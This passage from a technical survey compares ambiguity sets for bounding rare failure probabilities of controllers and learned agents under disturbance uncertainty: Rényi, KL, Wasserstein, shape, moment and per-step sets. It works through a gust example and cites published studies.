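A physical limit on the size of a systematic error can justify using the high orders. Atar and colleagues consider Brownian motion over one unit of time with an unknown drift that may vary with position but never exceeds 0.1 in size. This limit keeps the divergence at or below 0.005 for every order. The nominal probability that the path rises above 4 is $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Optimising over the order gives an upper bound of $9.8 \times 10^{-5}$, while a constant drift of 0.1 would give a probability of $9.4 \times 10^{-5}$. The tightness of the bound depends mostly on the assumption that the noise around the drift is exactly Brownian.

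An analyst who has no such limit can start from a weaker assumption about tails. Birrell and colleagues first choose a distribution for the likelihood ratio under the nominal model, which specifies how often the ratio exceeds each level. This distribution gives a limit on $R_\alpha$ at each order. Their ambiguity set contains every model that satisfies all these limits, including any whose likelihood ratio has the chosen distribution. Their motivating data are the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, with very few observations in the tails.

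One of their families lets the likelihood ratio have a power-law tail. In the gust example, the member of that family with a KL divergence of 0.005 has a likelihood ratio above 2 in about one nominal episode in 4,700, and its Rényi divergence is finite for orders below 10.7. The resulting set still contains the shifted model. At $p_0 = 10^{-6}$, the tail assumption lowers the bound from $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ for the plain KL ball to $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$, a factor of about 180. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the application, but engineers can discuss it more easily than the radius of a KL ball.

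### Which parameters matter most

Knowing which parts of the nominal model the failure probability depends on helps when building an ambiguity set. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2019) studies the derivative of $\log P_\theta(A)$ with respect to a parameter $\theta$, which is the relative change in the failure probability per unit change in $\theta$. This derivative equals the average over the failure set of the score $W$, the derivative of the log-density with respect to $\theta$.

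The standard Cramér–Rao bound on this derivative grows like $1/\sqrt{p_0}$, so it says almost nothing about a rare event. Dupuis and colleagues derive a better one from the Rényi bound by letting the alternative model approach the nominal one. Jensen's inequality gives the same result directly. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[W \mid A]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tW} \mid A] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{tW}]}{p_0}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[W \mid A] \le \inf_{t>0} \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[e^{tW}] + \log(1/p_0)}{t}.$$

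The right side, their sensitivity index, holds for every event with probability at least $p_0$. An analyst can therefore compute it once, without simulating any failures. For the mean of a standard normal variable it equals $\sqrt{2\log(1/p_0)}$. (Their normal example prints $2M+1$ under the root, where $M = \log(1/p_0)$, but their general formula gives $2M$.) For the gust example at $p_0 = 10^{-6}$:

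| Parameter | Exact derivative | Sensitivity index | Cramér–Rao bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of every gust | 49.5 | 52.6 | 10,000 |
| Correlation between each pair of gusts | 1,160 | 1,540 | 70,000 |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.0001 therefore raises the failure probability by about 12%, while raising every mean by the same amount raises it by 0.5%. An analyst with limited data would do better to use it to estimate the correlation. The index covers only small changes in parameters the analyst thought to include, so it can guide the choice of an ambiguity set but not replace one.

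### Limits on the likelihood ratio

As the order goes to infinity, $\alpha R_\alpha$ tends to the logarithm of the largest value of the likelihood ratio. Limiting that value to $M$ gives the simplest set of all. If no event is more than $M$ times as probable as under the nominal model, then

$$q = M p_0,$$

up to a maximum of 1. The bound is proportional to $p_0$, so making the agent ten times safer under the nominal model makes the bound ten times lower. This set allowed the highest nominal risk in the comparison of 25 normal models.

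No finite $M$ covers a model with a heavier tail than the nominal one, which rules out even the shifted model. Birrell and colleagues call this restriction untenable in many cases, including the batteries they study.

A wider nominal model repairs this. Replace the standard normal distribution of $X$ by a normal distribution with variance $s^2 > 1$. The density of the model shifted by $m$, divided by that of the wider one, is

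$$s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

which now has a maximum, at $x = ms^2/(s^2-1)$. Its value there is

$$M = s\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m^2}{2(s^2-1)}\right).$$

For $m = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 1.02$, this gives $M = 1.30$. The failure probability under the wider model is $1.26 \times 10^{-6}$, and multiplying it by $M$ gives a bound of $1.63 \times 10^{-6}$, less than 0.1% above the failure probability under the shifted model. The bound is this tight because the ratio peaks at $X = 5.1$, just inside the failure set, and is nearly constant over the episodes that fail. A different $p_0$ would need a different $s$.

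How the analyst widens the model matters when the disturbance has many dimensions. Adding the same random breeze to all 100 gusts in an episode, with a standard deviation of 0.014, raises the variance of $X$ to 1.02 and leaves all other patterns of wind unchanged. The bound of $1.63 \times 10^{-6}$ then covers an error that shifts every gust's mean equally. To cover errors in the mean with any pattern over time and the same Euclidean length, the analyst can raise the variance of each gust separately to 1.01. Each gust then increases $M$, which reaches 2.7 over the 100 gusts and raises the bound to $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$. This increase is modest, but it would not be with thousands of time steps.

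A likelihood-ratio limit is easiest to justify when the uncertainty is about the mix of conditions. Suppose that a tenth of the recorded flights were on gusty days and that the nominal model reproduces the whole record. An aircraft that flies only on gusty days then meets no disturbance more than ten times as often as in the nominal model, so $M = 10$ covers it. This limit also covers any other change in the mix, as long as each type of day makes up at least a tenth of the record, but it gives no protection against types of day missing from the record.

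### Robust extreme value analysis

Statisticians often use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of an event more extreme than any on record. Its central theorem is that if the largest of many independent observations, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, then that limit belongs to a family with a single shape parameter $\gamma$. A positive $\gamma$ means a power-law tail with exponent $1/\gamma$, a zero $\gamma$ means a light tail such as the normal or exponential, and a negative $\gamma$ means the variable has a finite upper limit. The theorem is exact only in the limit, and nobody can check from a finite record how close the limit is.

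Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, put a Rényi ball around the fitted distribution and ask what happens to its tail. For orders above 1, the worst-case tail has the shape parameter

$$\gamma^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\gamma.$$

This follows from the rate for power divergences, $p_0^{1-1/\alpha}$, which turns a tail that falls like $x^{-1/\gamma}$ into one that falls like $x^{-(1-1/\alpha)/\gamma}$. The radius changes the height of the worst-case tail but not its exponent.

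| Fitted tail | Worst case, order above 1 | Worst case, KL |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential ($\gamma = 0$) | Light, $\gamma^* = 0$ | Power law, falls roughly like $1/x$ |
| Power law ($\gamma > 0$) | Power law with a smaller exponent | Falls more slowly than any power |
| Finite upper limit ($\gamma < 0$) | Same limit, slower approach to it | Same limit, logarithmic approach to it |

A ball of order above 1 therefore preserves the qualitative character of the tail. With a KL ball around an exponential tail, by contrast, the worst-case tail probability falls so slowly that a distribution with that tail would have an infinite mean.

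The formula also gives a way to choose the order. Blanchet and Murthy pick $\alpha$ so that $\gamma^*$ matches the upper end of a confidence interval for $\gamma$, then estimate the radius from the data with a nearest-neighbour method. Birghila and colleagues later chose $\alpha$ the same way for the Danish fire claims. Blanchet and Murthy's first example uses 48 yearly maxima of daily rainfall at a site in south-west England. The fitted model has $\gamma = 0.107$ and a 100-year level (the daily rainfall exceeded once in 100 years) of 98.6 mm, with a 95% margin of ±17.7 mm. With $\alpha = 2$ and a radius of 0.05 (0.025 in the normalisation used here), the worst-case 100-year level is about 132 mm. Under the fitted model, rainfall would reach 132 mm about once in 670 years.

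A second, artificial example uses data with a gap in the tail. Each of 2,000 observations comes from a power law, but 50 is added to every value above 5, so nothing falls between 5 and 55. The goal is to estimate the level that one observation in a thousand exceeds. The standard method's 95% interval lay far below the true level for most ways of dividing the data into blocks, while the robust upper bound was above the true level for every block size. Blanchet and Murthy got this result by fixing $\gamma^*$ at 1, using the knowledge that the mean is finite. The bound was very cautious when the blocks were small.

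The method suits a quantity with a long record of roughly independent observations, such as daily peak wind speed. It bounds how often that quantity exceeds a given level. Turning this into a bound on the failure probability requires a level below which the agent does not fail.

### Shape constraints

Restricting the shape of the density, instead of its distance from a nominal model, also excludes implausible models. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, assume only that the density of a single variable is convex beyond some threshold $a$, so that it falls ever less steeply. All the common parametric families satisfy this far enough into the tail. The data are then used to estimate an interval for the probability of exceeding $a$, an interval for the density at $a$, and a limit on how steeply the density falls there. Even a small sample can be enough for these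 estimates, because none of them concerns the far tail.

To find the worst convex tail, let $\beta$ be the probability of exceeding $a$, $\eta$ the density at $a$, and $\nu$ the steepness of the density there. Every convex tail is a mixture of triangles with varying base lengths. Let $Y$ be a random base length drawn from a suitably weighted version of the distribution of these lengths. The three inputs then fix the mean of $Y$ at $\eta/\nu$ and its mean square at $2\beta/\nu$, so the search over all convex densities reduces to a search over distributions with these two moments. The worst-case density has only a few straight pieces. Either it ends at a finite point, or its last piece grows longer and flatter without limit, and some of the probability moves off to infinity.

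For an open-ended failure event, the second case is a serious problem. The probability of exceeding $a + c$ is $\tfrac{\nu}{2}$ times the average of $(Y-c)^2$ over lengths above $c$. Once $c \ge \eta/\nu$, its largest possible value is

$$\beta - \frac{\eta^2}{2\nu},$$

which does not depend on $c$. Suppose that an analyst knows the three inputs for $X$ in the gust example exactly. The bound on the probability that $X$ exceeds 4.753 is then $6.1 \times 10^{-4}$ with $a = 3$ and $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ with $a = 4$, and a sturdier controller would get the same numbers. Moving $a$ outwards helps, but only three nominal episodes in 100,000 have $X > 4$, so estimating the density and its slope there would take a very large record.

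The method does better for a failure region of limited width close to the data. Lam and Mottet drew 200 observations from a lognormal distribution and bounded the probability of a value between 4 and 5, where the sample had none. The true probability is $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$. Convexity beyond 3.1 gave an upper bound of $8.8 \times 10^{-3}$ at 95% confidence. The usual alternative, fitting a generalized Pareto tail, gave an upper limit of $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, which is too low. They then repeated the experiment with 100 fresh samples and several intervals:

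| Interval | True probability | Average convex-tail bound | Convex-tail bound high enough | Average Pareto limit | Pareto limit high enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | $2.1 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-2}$ | 94% | $3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | 62% |
| 6 to 7 | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 100% | $5.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 51% |
| 9 to 10 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 100% | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 37% |

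The convex-tail bound is reliable but falls very slowly, and for the last interval it is about 660 times too high. The Pareto limit is closer on average, but for that interval it lies below the true value in most samples. Lam and Mottet recommend the Pareto fit when the goal is the right order of magnitude, and their own bound when a guarantee is needed.

Disturbances usually have several components. In *Orthounimodal Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Lam, Liu and Zhang (2021) assume that the density never rises as any one component moves away from its most common value. This orthounimodal shape has no parameter to estimate, so an analyst can impose it without data. The analyst then uses data to set additional constraints, such as limits on the probability of a moderately extreme region. If the shape assumption is right and these constraints hold with 95% confidence, the worst-case failure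 probability is an upper limit on the true one with the same confidence. The theory covers any number of dimensions, but they give a practical algorithm only for two.

For example, suppose that a crosswind and a sensor error both exceed moderate thresholds in 1% of episodes, and that each has a physical upper limit. The agent fails only if both lie in the top tenth of the range between threshold and limit. Since the density does not rise as either variable increases, each top tenth contains at most a tenth of the probability along its line. The failure region therefore contains at most a hundredth of the 1%, so the failure probability is at most $10^{-4}$. The argument would fail without the upper limits, as it does for convex tails.

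Both sets rely on the assumption that larger disturbances are never more common than smaller ones. This is often plausible for sensor noise with a single cause, but it is false for the stormy wind model, where rare storms give the density of $X$ a second hump at 100. The assumption is riskier for an output of the system, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, than for a disturbance. A trained policy can switch abruptly from one behaviour to another, which could put a hump or a gap in the output's distribution even if every disturbance has a smooth distribution.

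### Moment constraints

When the analyst knows only a few averages, such as the mean and variance of a disturbance, the ambiguity set contains every distribution with those averages, and no nominal model is needed. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) uses this approach to bound the probability that a dynamical system enters an unsafe region within a finite time. The system's initial state is random, but its motion is otherwise deterministic. Satellite operators face a problem of this kind when they estimate collision risk from an imprecise orbit measurement.

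The method describes the motion through distributions instead of individual trajectories. A linear equation connects the distribution of initial states, the distribution of final states and the average time the system spends in each region. Finding the worst case then becomes an infinite-dimensional linear optimisation problem, which a sequence of finite-dimensional problems approximates. Each of these gives a valid upper bound, and under mild assumptions the bounds converge to the true worst case.

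The dual problem resembles the search for a barrier function, a well-known tool for proving that a system is safe. Such a function can be a polynomial $v$ of time and state that is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe region and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory that enters the region must have started with $v$ at least 1, so by Markov's inequality the probability of entering is at most the average initial value of $v$. Because $v$ is a polynomial, this average depends only on the moments of the initial state.

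Loureiro and Cunis also allow moments that are known only within intervals. For a fixed $v$, widening an interval raises the bound by the extra width multiplied by the size of the corresponding coefficient. Choosing a new $v$ can only lower the result, so the worst case grows at most linearly with the interval widths.

Even linear growth can be a problem, because small errors in a standard deviation mean large errors in high moments. The gust example shows this without any dynamics, since failure there means $X > 4.753$. Given only a mean of zero and a variance of $v$, the best bound is $v/(v + 4.753^2)$, by Cantelli's inequality. Higher even moments give the bound $\mathbb{E}[X^{2k}]/4.753^{2k}$. The table assumes a mean of zero and takes the upper limit on each moment from a normal distribution with the largest standard deviation allowed.

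| | Standard deviation exactly 1 | Up to 1.1 | Up to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability if $X$ is normal | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Bound from the mean and variance | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Bound from the 6th moment | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.015 |
| Bound from the 22nd moment | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.13 |

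The variance bound is weak but barely changes with the uncertainty. The 22nd moment gives a far better bound when the analyst knows that moment exactly, but a worse one than the variance when the standard deviation could be 1.5. Under the nominal model, values of $X$ near 4.7 contribute most to the 22nd moment, so estimating it from data requires observations at about the failure threshold. The Rényi divergence of order 53 had the same problem.

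Low moments are the easiest of these inputs to justify, since a moderate sample or an instrument's specification can supply a mean and a variance. They suit failures that are not very rare, or a first check that makes no assumption about tails. The finite optimisation problems work with polynomials, so a learned agent's network in the control loop would first need a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound. Loureiro and Cunis's setting also excludes gusts that arrive during the episode, because all its randomness is in the initial state.

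## Disturbances that act at every time step

Most of the balls in the earlier sections contain distributions over whole disturbance trajectories. But disturbances arrive one at a time, and an analyst often knows more about a single gust than about an entire episode. Limiting the error in the disturbance distribution at each step uses that knowledge.

### Where to place the set

A trajectory ball limits the total discrepancy between $Q$ and $P_0$ over the whole episode. A per-step ambiguity set limits it separately at each step, given the history. Write $x_{<t}$ for the disturbances before step $t$. With KL and a per-step radius $\varepsilon$, the set contains every $Q$ for which

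$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{at every step and after every history.}$$

The distribution of the next gust may change over time and depend on all earlier gusts, as long as it stays close to the nominal one. (When the disturbances are other drivers' moves, this leaves some room for drivers who react.)

A repeated-independent set is narrower still, containing only models that draw every disturbance independently from one unknown distribution $H$. If the nominal model draws each gust independently from $G$, the set contains the model for every $H$ with $\mathrm{KL}(H \,\|\, G) \le \varepsilon$.

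A constant error in the mean fits into all of these sets. A breeze that stays constant during an episode but varies between episodes does not fit into a repeated-independent set, because it makes the gusts dependent. If the breeze never exceeds 0.1 standard deviations, a per-step radius of 0.005 is large enough to include it. If the breeze is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, no per-step radius is large enough, because the expected value of the next gust can be arbitrarily high after a long run of very strong gusts. A trajectory ball of radius 0.153 contains this model, because such runs are rare and add little to the total divergence.

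### The chain rule for KL

The density of a trajectory is the product of the densities of its steps, each given the history. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore a sum with one term per step. Averaging each term under $Q$, over the next disturbance and then over the history, gives the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_0(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

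In a per-step set, every term is at most $\varepsilon$, so the total is at most $T\varepsilon$. A repeated-independent model uses the same $H$ after every history and so belongs to the per-step set. Hence

$$\text{repeated-independent set}(\varepsilon) \;\subset\; \text{per-step set}(\varepsilon) \;\subset\; \text{trajectory ball}(T\varepsilon),$$

and the worst-case failure probabilities follow the same order. The trajectory bound is always valid for the smaller sets, but it may be far too high for them.

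For the chi-squared divergence, $1$ plus the divergence multiplies across steps, so the trajectory ball needs a radius of $(1+\varepsilon)^T - 1$. This is close to $T\varepsilon$ in a short episode but grows exponentially in a long one. Order-1 Wasserstein distances add up if the nominal disturbances are independent across steps and the trajectory metric sums the distances at each step.

The chain rule also holds for reverse KL, with the averages taken under the nominal model. Lu and Yi (2026) use this version in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* for systems with finitely many states. They estimate the transition probabilities from each state by sampling, and they use reverse KL so that their sets can include transitions that the sample missed. Pinsker's inequality then turns the total divergence $T\varepsilon$ into a limit of $\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$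 on the error in a failure probability. This limit is suitable for their power-grid example, where the allowed probability of overload is 0.15. For the gusts, with a total divergence of 0.005, the limit would be 0.05, which is far too large to be useful for a one-in-a-million failure.

### Invented dependence

The shifted model, in which every gust has a mean of 0.01, adds a KL divergence of 0.00005 per step, for a total equal to the radius of 0.005 used earlier. The trajectory ball's bound of $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ is more than 500 times the shifted model's failure probability of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$.

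Most of the gap comes from dependence between gusts. In the worst-case distribution, 0.087% of episodes are failures, and in those episodes the gusts average about half a standard deviation. A run of strong gusts therefore makes further strong gusts more likely, although the nominal gusts are independent. Late in a failing episode, the next gust typically has an expected value near 0.5. Its distribution then diverges from the nominal one by about 0.1, roughly 2,000 times the per-step radius. The trajectory ball still includes this worst-case distribution because the chain rule averages the per-step divergences over histories, and few histories lead to failure. The dependence would be hard to detect in a record of gusts because the correlation between any two is only about 0.0002.

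Blanchet, Dolan and Lam (2014), in *Robust Rare-Event Performance Analysis with Natural Non-Convex Constraints*, analyse this effect for the average of $n$ independent terms. If the terms are also independent under the true model, the probability that the average exceeds a fixed high level typically falls exponentially in $n$. They prove that the bound from a single KL ball, which is roughly the radius divided by $\log(1/p_0)$, falls no faster than $1/n$ as long as the radius stays above some positive number and grows more slowly than $n$. Shrinking the radius enough to make the bound accurate would require a sample size that grows exponentially with $n$.

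Requiring the gusts to be independent removes the invented dependence but makes the worst case hard to compute. Suppose the gusts are independent in each of two models, with mean 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other, and a coin toss before each episode picks the model. The gusts in this mixture are dependent, so the set of independent models is not convex. Searching over $H$ does not help, because the failure probability is a polynomial of degree $n$ in $H$ and need not be concave. The search can stop at a local maximum that understates the worst case.

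Blanchet and colleagues avoid the problem by maximising the rate of decay in place of the probability itself. For independent terms from $H$, the probability that the average exceeds $a$ is roughly $e^{-n I_H(a)}$, where

$$I_H(a) = \sup_\theta \big\{ \theta a - \log \mathbb{E}_H[e^{\theta X}] \big\}.$$

The logarithm is concave in $H$, so $I_H(a)$ is convex in $H$, and finding the $H$ with the slowest decay is a convex problem. They solve it for distributions on finitely many values with the Frank–Wolfe method. Each iteration finds the $\theta$ that attains the supremum for the current $H$ and uses it to form a linear approximation of the rate. It then minimises that approximation over the KL ball and moves $H$ part of the way towards the minimiser, which is the nominal distribution with its probabilities multiplied by an exponential factor and rescaled.

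In one of their examples, each term is the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The nominal coin is fair, the true coin lands heads 55% of the time, and the rare event is an average above 8. The divergence is 0.05 per term. Solving their equations for this case shows how much independence matters:

| | Probability falls, per extra term, by a factor of about | Probability for 10 terms |
|---|---|---|
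| Nominal model | 7 | $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| True model | 4 | $4.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Worst case with independent terms | 3 | at most $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Worst case over a single ball | 1 (it levels off) | 0.028 |

In their other example, they estimated the probabilities of ten possible values from 300 observations, with a divergence of about 0.02 per term. The bound that assumed independence was again much closer to the truth.

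A similar trade-off arises with Wasserstein sets. In *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) study disturbances with several independent components, which may have different distributions. They compare an ordinary ball with a set that gives each component its own ball and keeps the components independent. The second set is tighter but not convex, and they can compute its worst case only for sums or products of functions that each depend on one component. They therefore propose a slightly larger, convex set that gives up independence but still limits how far each component may move.

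They tested the sets on two drones that must reach an area by a deadline, using 18 past observations. The true probability that at least one drone arrives in time is 0.975, and the mission needs a guaranteed probability of at least 0.8. The convex set met this requirement in 90% of 30 trials, compared with 17% for the ordinary ball. The method uses every combination of observed components, so two drones require $18^2 = 324$ combinations. A sequence of 100 gusts would require $18^{100}$, so the method is better suited to a few independent sources of uncertainty than to a long sequence.

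### One enormous gust

The repeated-independent set contains worse models than the shifted one. Suppose that one gust in 31 million is a jump of about 56 standard deviations and the others are nominal. This model also has a KL divergence of 0.00005 per gust, but its failure probability is $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$, more than twice that of the shifted model. A jump that large is absurd for a real gust. The set still includes the model because its divergence is roughly the jump's probability multiplied by half the square of the jump's size in standard deviations, and a low enough probability makes that product as small as required.

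In longer episodes, jumps dominate completely. The table compares episodes of 100 and 1,000 gusts for a controller that fails when the average gust exceeds 0.4753. The per-step radius is 0.00005 in both cases, and the jumps in the longer episode are larger and rarer.

| | 100 gusts | 1,000 gusts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-51}$ |
| Every gust has mean 0.01 | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-49}$ |
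| Independent gusts with rare jumps | $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Bound from the trajectory ball | $8.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |

An analyst who checked only small shifts in the mean would understate the worst case for 1,000 gusts by more than 40 orders of magnitude. With jumps, the failure probability falls only in inverse proportion to the length of the episode. The exponential decay in the coin example depends on no term exceeding 10.

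Jumps are possible because a KL ball around a light-tailed distribution contains heavy-tailed ones. *What's in a ball?* shows that a distribution has a finite KL divergence from an exponential one essentially whenever its mean is finite. For a normal distribution, the condition is a finite variance, which many power laws satisfy. If gusts physically cannot exceed 10 standard deviations, jumps of that size add only about $10^{-8}$ to the failure probability over 100 gusts, and small shifts are again the main concern.

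Order-1 Wasserstein sets are even more exposed to large jumps, because a jump uses up the radius in proportion to its size, not its square. With a per-step radius of 0.01, just enough to allow a mean of 0.01, rare independent jumps of about 61 standard deviations give a failure probability of 0.015. The trajectory ball of radius 1, measured by the sum of the changes, gives 0.039. Requiring independence therefore lowers this bound by less than a factor of three.

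Huang and colleagues work out how much of each term's tail an analyst needs to know to estimate the probability that a sum of $n$ terms exceeds its expected value by an amount proportional to $n$. For light tails, the estimate remains accurate if the analyst cuts off each term's distribution at a level proportional to $\log n$. For power-law tails, a single term usually supplies the whole excess. A cut-off smaller than that excess by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ therefore removes almost the entire probability, and their guarantee of accuracy requires a cut-off that grows faster than $n$.

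The amount of data needed differs just as sharply between light-tailed and heavy-tailed terms. Resampling observed values cannot produce a term larger than the largest one observed, so it cuts off the tail of the distribution. For a sum of 100 terms and a target probability of $10^{-7}$, their formulas, which they describe as intuitive and not fully rigorous, imply that about 1,400 observations are enough for exponential terms, while power-law terms need more than a billion. Their simulations of such sums broadly agree. With 10,000 observations, about half of the estimates for light-tailed terms were within 50% of the true value. With 100 million observations, more than three quarters of the estimates for the two heaviest power laws missed nearly all of the probability.

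A KL ball around a light-tailed model can therefore make an easy problem hard. Estimating the failure probability under the nominal gust model requires little knowledge of the far tail, but the ball also contains distributions for which that probability depends mainly on the far tail. Before relying on a per-step KL set, an analyst needs a limit on the size of single disturbances or on how heavy their tails can be.

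### The disturbance as an opponent

Per-step sets have a computational advantage: an analyst can find the worst case one step at a time. Imagine a game in which an opponent chooses the distribution of each disturbance from the set $\mathcal{D}$ of allowed distributions, after seeing the current state. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest probability of failure from state $s$ at time $t$. It equals 1 if the system has already failed, and at the end of the episode it is 0 otherwise. At earlier times,

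$$V_t(s) = \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mu}\big[V_{t+1}(f(s, \pi(s), w))\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $f$ gives the next state. Working backwards from the end yields $V_0$ at the starting state, which is the worst-case failure probability. This is robust dynamic programming. It works because the opponent gets a fresh allowance at every step, so past choices affect the future only through the state.

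In the gust example, the state is the running total. The opponent's best strategy is to push gently when the total is high and otherwise to rely on rare jumps. A rough calculation that adds the two effects puts the per-step worst case near $5 \times 10^{-6}$, only slightly above the $3.6 \times 10^{-6}$ from independent jumps and far below the trajectory bound. Allowing the distribution to depend on the history therefore raises the worst case only a little here, provided that the limit applies after every history.

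Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, use this game to design a controller as well as to evaluate one. A reach-avoid task requires the system to reach a target region without leaving a safe region first. At each step the controller chooses an action, and the opponent then chooses a disturbance distribution from a Wasserstein ball of order $k$ and radius $\varepsilon$. If $v$ is the probability of success from the next state onwards, the opponent's problem is to minimise its average. When the nominal distribution puts probabilities $p_i$ on finitely many recorded disturbances $\hat{w}_i$, duality turns this into

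$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ -\lambda \varepsilon^k + \sum_i p_i \inf_{w} \big[ v(f(s,u,w)) + \lambda\, d(w, \hat{w}_i)^k \big] \Big\},$$

where $u$ is the action and $d$ the distance between disturbances. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price on movement. For each recorded disturbance, the formula finds the replacement that reduces the chance of success most, after paying that price. The theory requires the disturbances to lie in a bounded region, which also rules out arbitrarily large jumps.

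They tested the method on a heater that must bring a room to between 24.4 and 24.6 °C within 12 steps and keep it between 23 and 26 °C until then. The true disturbance was uniform between −0.12 and 0.12, but the method received only a few samples of it. Each row of the table gives results from 100 trials. A design passes if its true probability of success exceeds 90%.

| Samples | Radius | Average success, robust | Average success, non-robust | Designs that pass, robust | Designs that pass, non-robust |
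|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 95.7% | 66.2% | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 95.8% | 85.5% | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 95.8% | 89.5% | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 95.8% | 93.0% | 100% | 86% |

The robust designs did better than the theory guarantees. With a single sample and a radius of 0.1, the ball does not contain the true distribution in about 18% of draws, yet 99 of the 100 designs passed. This is encouraging for design, but it is weak evidence about rare failures, because even the robust controllers failed about 4% of the time.

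### What the recursion needs from the state

The state must contain everything that affects the future. If failure depends on an accumulated quantity, the state must include the running total. Lu and Yi do this for cumulative safety costs by recording the remaining budget on a grid. They round the initial budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only raise the computed failure probability. A policy with memory adds its internal variables to the state, and a recurrent neural network may have hundreds.

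Computing $V_t$ usually means dividing the state space into a grid, and Chen and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The computation for each grid point typically also grows exponentially with the dimension of the disturbance. A truck and one other vehicle, each with a position and a velocity in two directions, have eight state variables in total, so a grid with 100 points per variable has $10^{16}$ points. Rare failures also require more accurate interpolation, because an error of $10^{-4}$ hardly matters when the failure probability is 4% but is 100 times as large as a failure probability of $10^{-6}$.

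For safety tasks, Chen and colleagues also offer a method without a grid. It searches for a barrier function that is at most 1 in the safe region and at most 0 outside it, and whose expected value falls by no more than a small amount per step even in the worst case. The probability of staying safe is then at least the function's initial value minus the total loss over all steps. In a one-dimensional example with 40 steps, the initial value was at least 0.96 and the loss was 0.0015 per step, which guarantees at least a 90% probability of staying safe. In simulation, the system stayed safe 99.3% of the time with a radius of 0.1 and 91.8% with a radius of 0.01. Guaranteeing a failure probability below $10^{-6}$ over 40 steps would require a loss of less than $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per step. The search assumes polynomial dynamics and produces a polynomial controller, so it does not apply directly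 to a trained network.

Another approach propagates the ambiguity set through the dynamics and checks it against the failure region at each time step. According to *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026), some earlier bounds of this kind, for linear systems with Wasserstein ambiguity sets, grow without limit over time, so they can't be used for long episodes. Later work gives conditions under which the ambiguity stays bounded, and gives tighter bounds for systems whose dynamics shrink deviations.

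### When the disturbance distribution is fixed

The game allows the distribution to change at every step. If the real distribution is unknown but fixed, the result is still a valid upper bound, though it may be too high. Chen and colleagues accept a potentially looser bound because requiring one distribution for all steps would turn the whole episode into a single high-dimensional problem, which they consider intractable.

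Whether the opponent gains from changing the transition rules over time depends on what else it may do. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) studies systems whose next state depends only on the current state and action. A set of transition rules is rectangular if the opponent can choose separately for every state. The opponent gains nothing by changing the rules over time if the set is rectangular, the policy is fixed and has no memory, and rewards are discounted over an unlimited future.

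The result fails when the opponent must apply one choice to all states, as with wind whose distribution does not depend on the aircraft's position. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a system with two states earns a reward whenever it stays in the same state. The opponent can use a rule that always leads to the first state, a rule that always leads to the second, or a mixture of the two. By alternating the two rules, the opponent makes the system switch at every step and never earn a reward. If the opponent must use the same mixture at every step, the system stays where it is at least half the time after the first step.

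The choice between a fixed and a history-dependent opponent should depend on what the analyst believes about the environment. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) recommends a fixed opponent when the real environment has the same states as the simulator but different transition probabilities, and a history-dependent one when hidden variables influence the environment, because past observations then help predict what comes next. A steady breeze that the simulator omits is one such hidden variable.

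The distinction matters most for agents that adapt during an episode. In many of the cases where Wang and colleagues find that dynamic programming fails, the controller can learn which fixed distribution it faces. For example, a drone might estimate the wind in its first minute and then correct for it. Under a per-step set, what the drone has learned does not restrict the opponent's next choice, so the bound does not reflect any benefit from adapting.

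## Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

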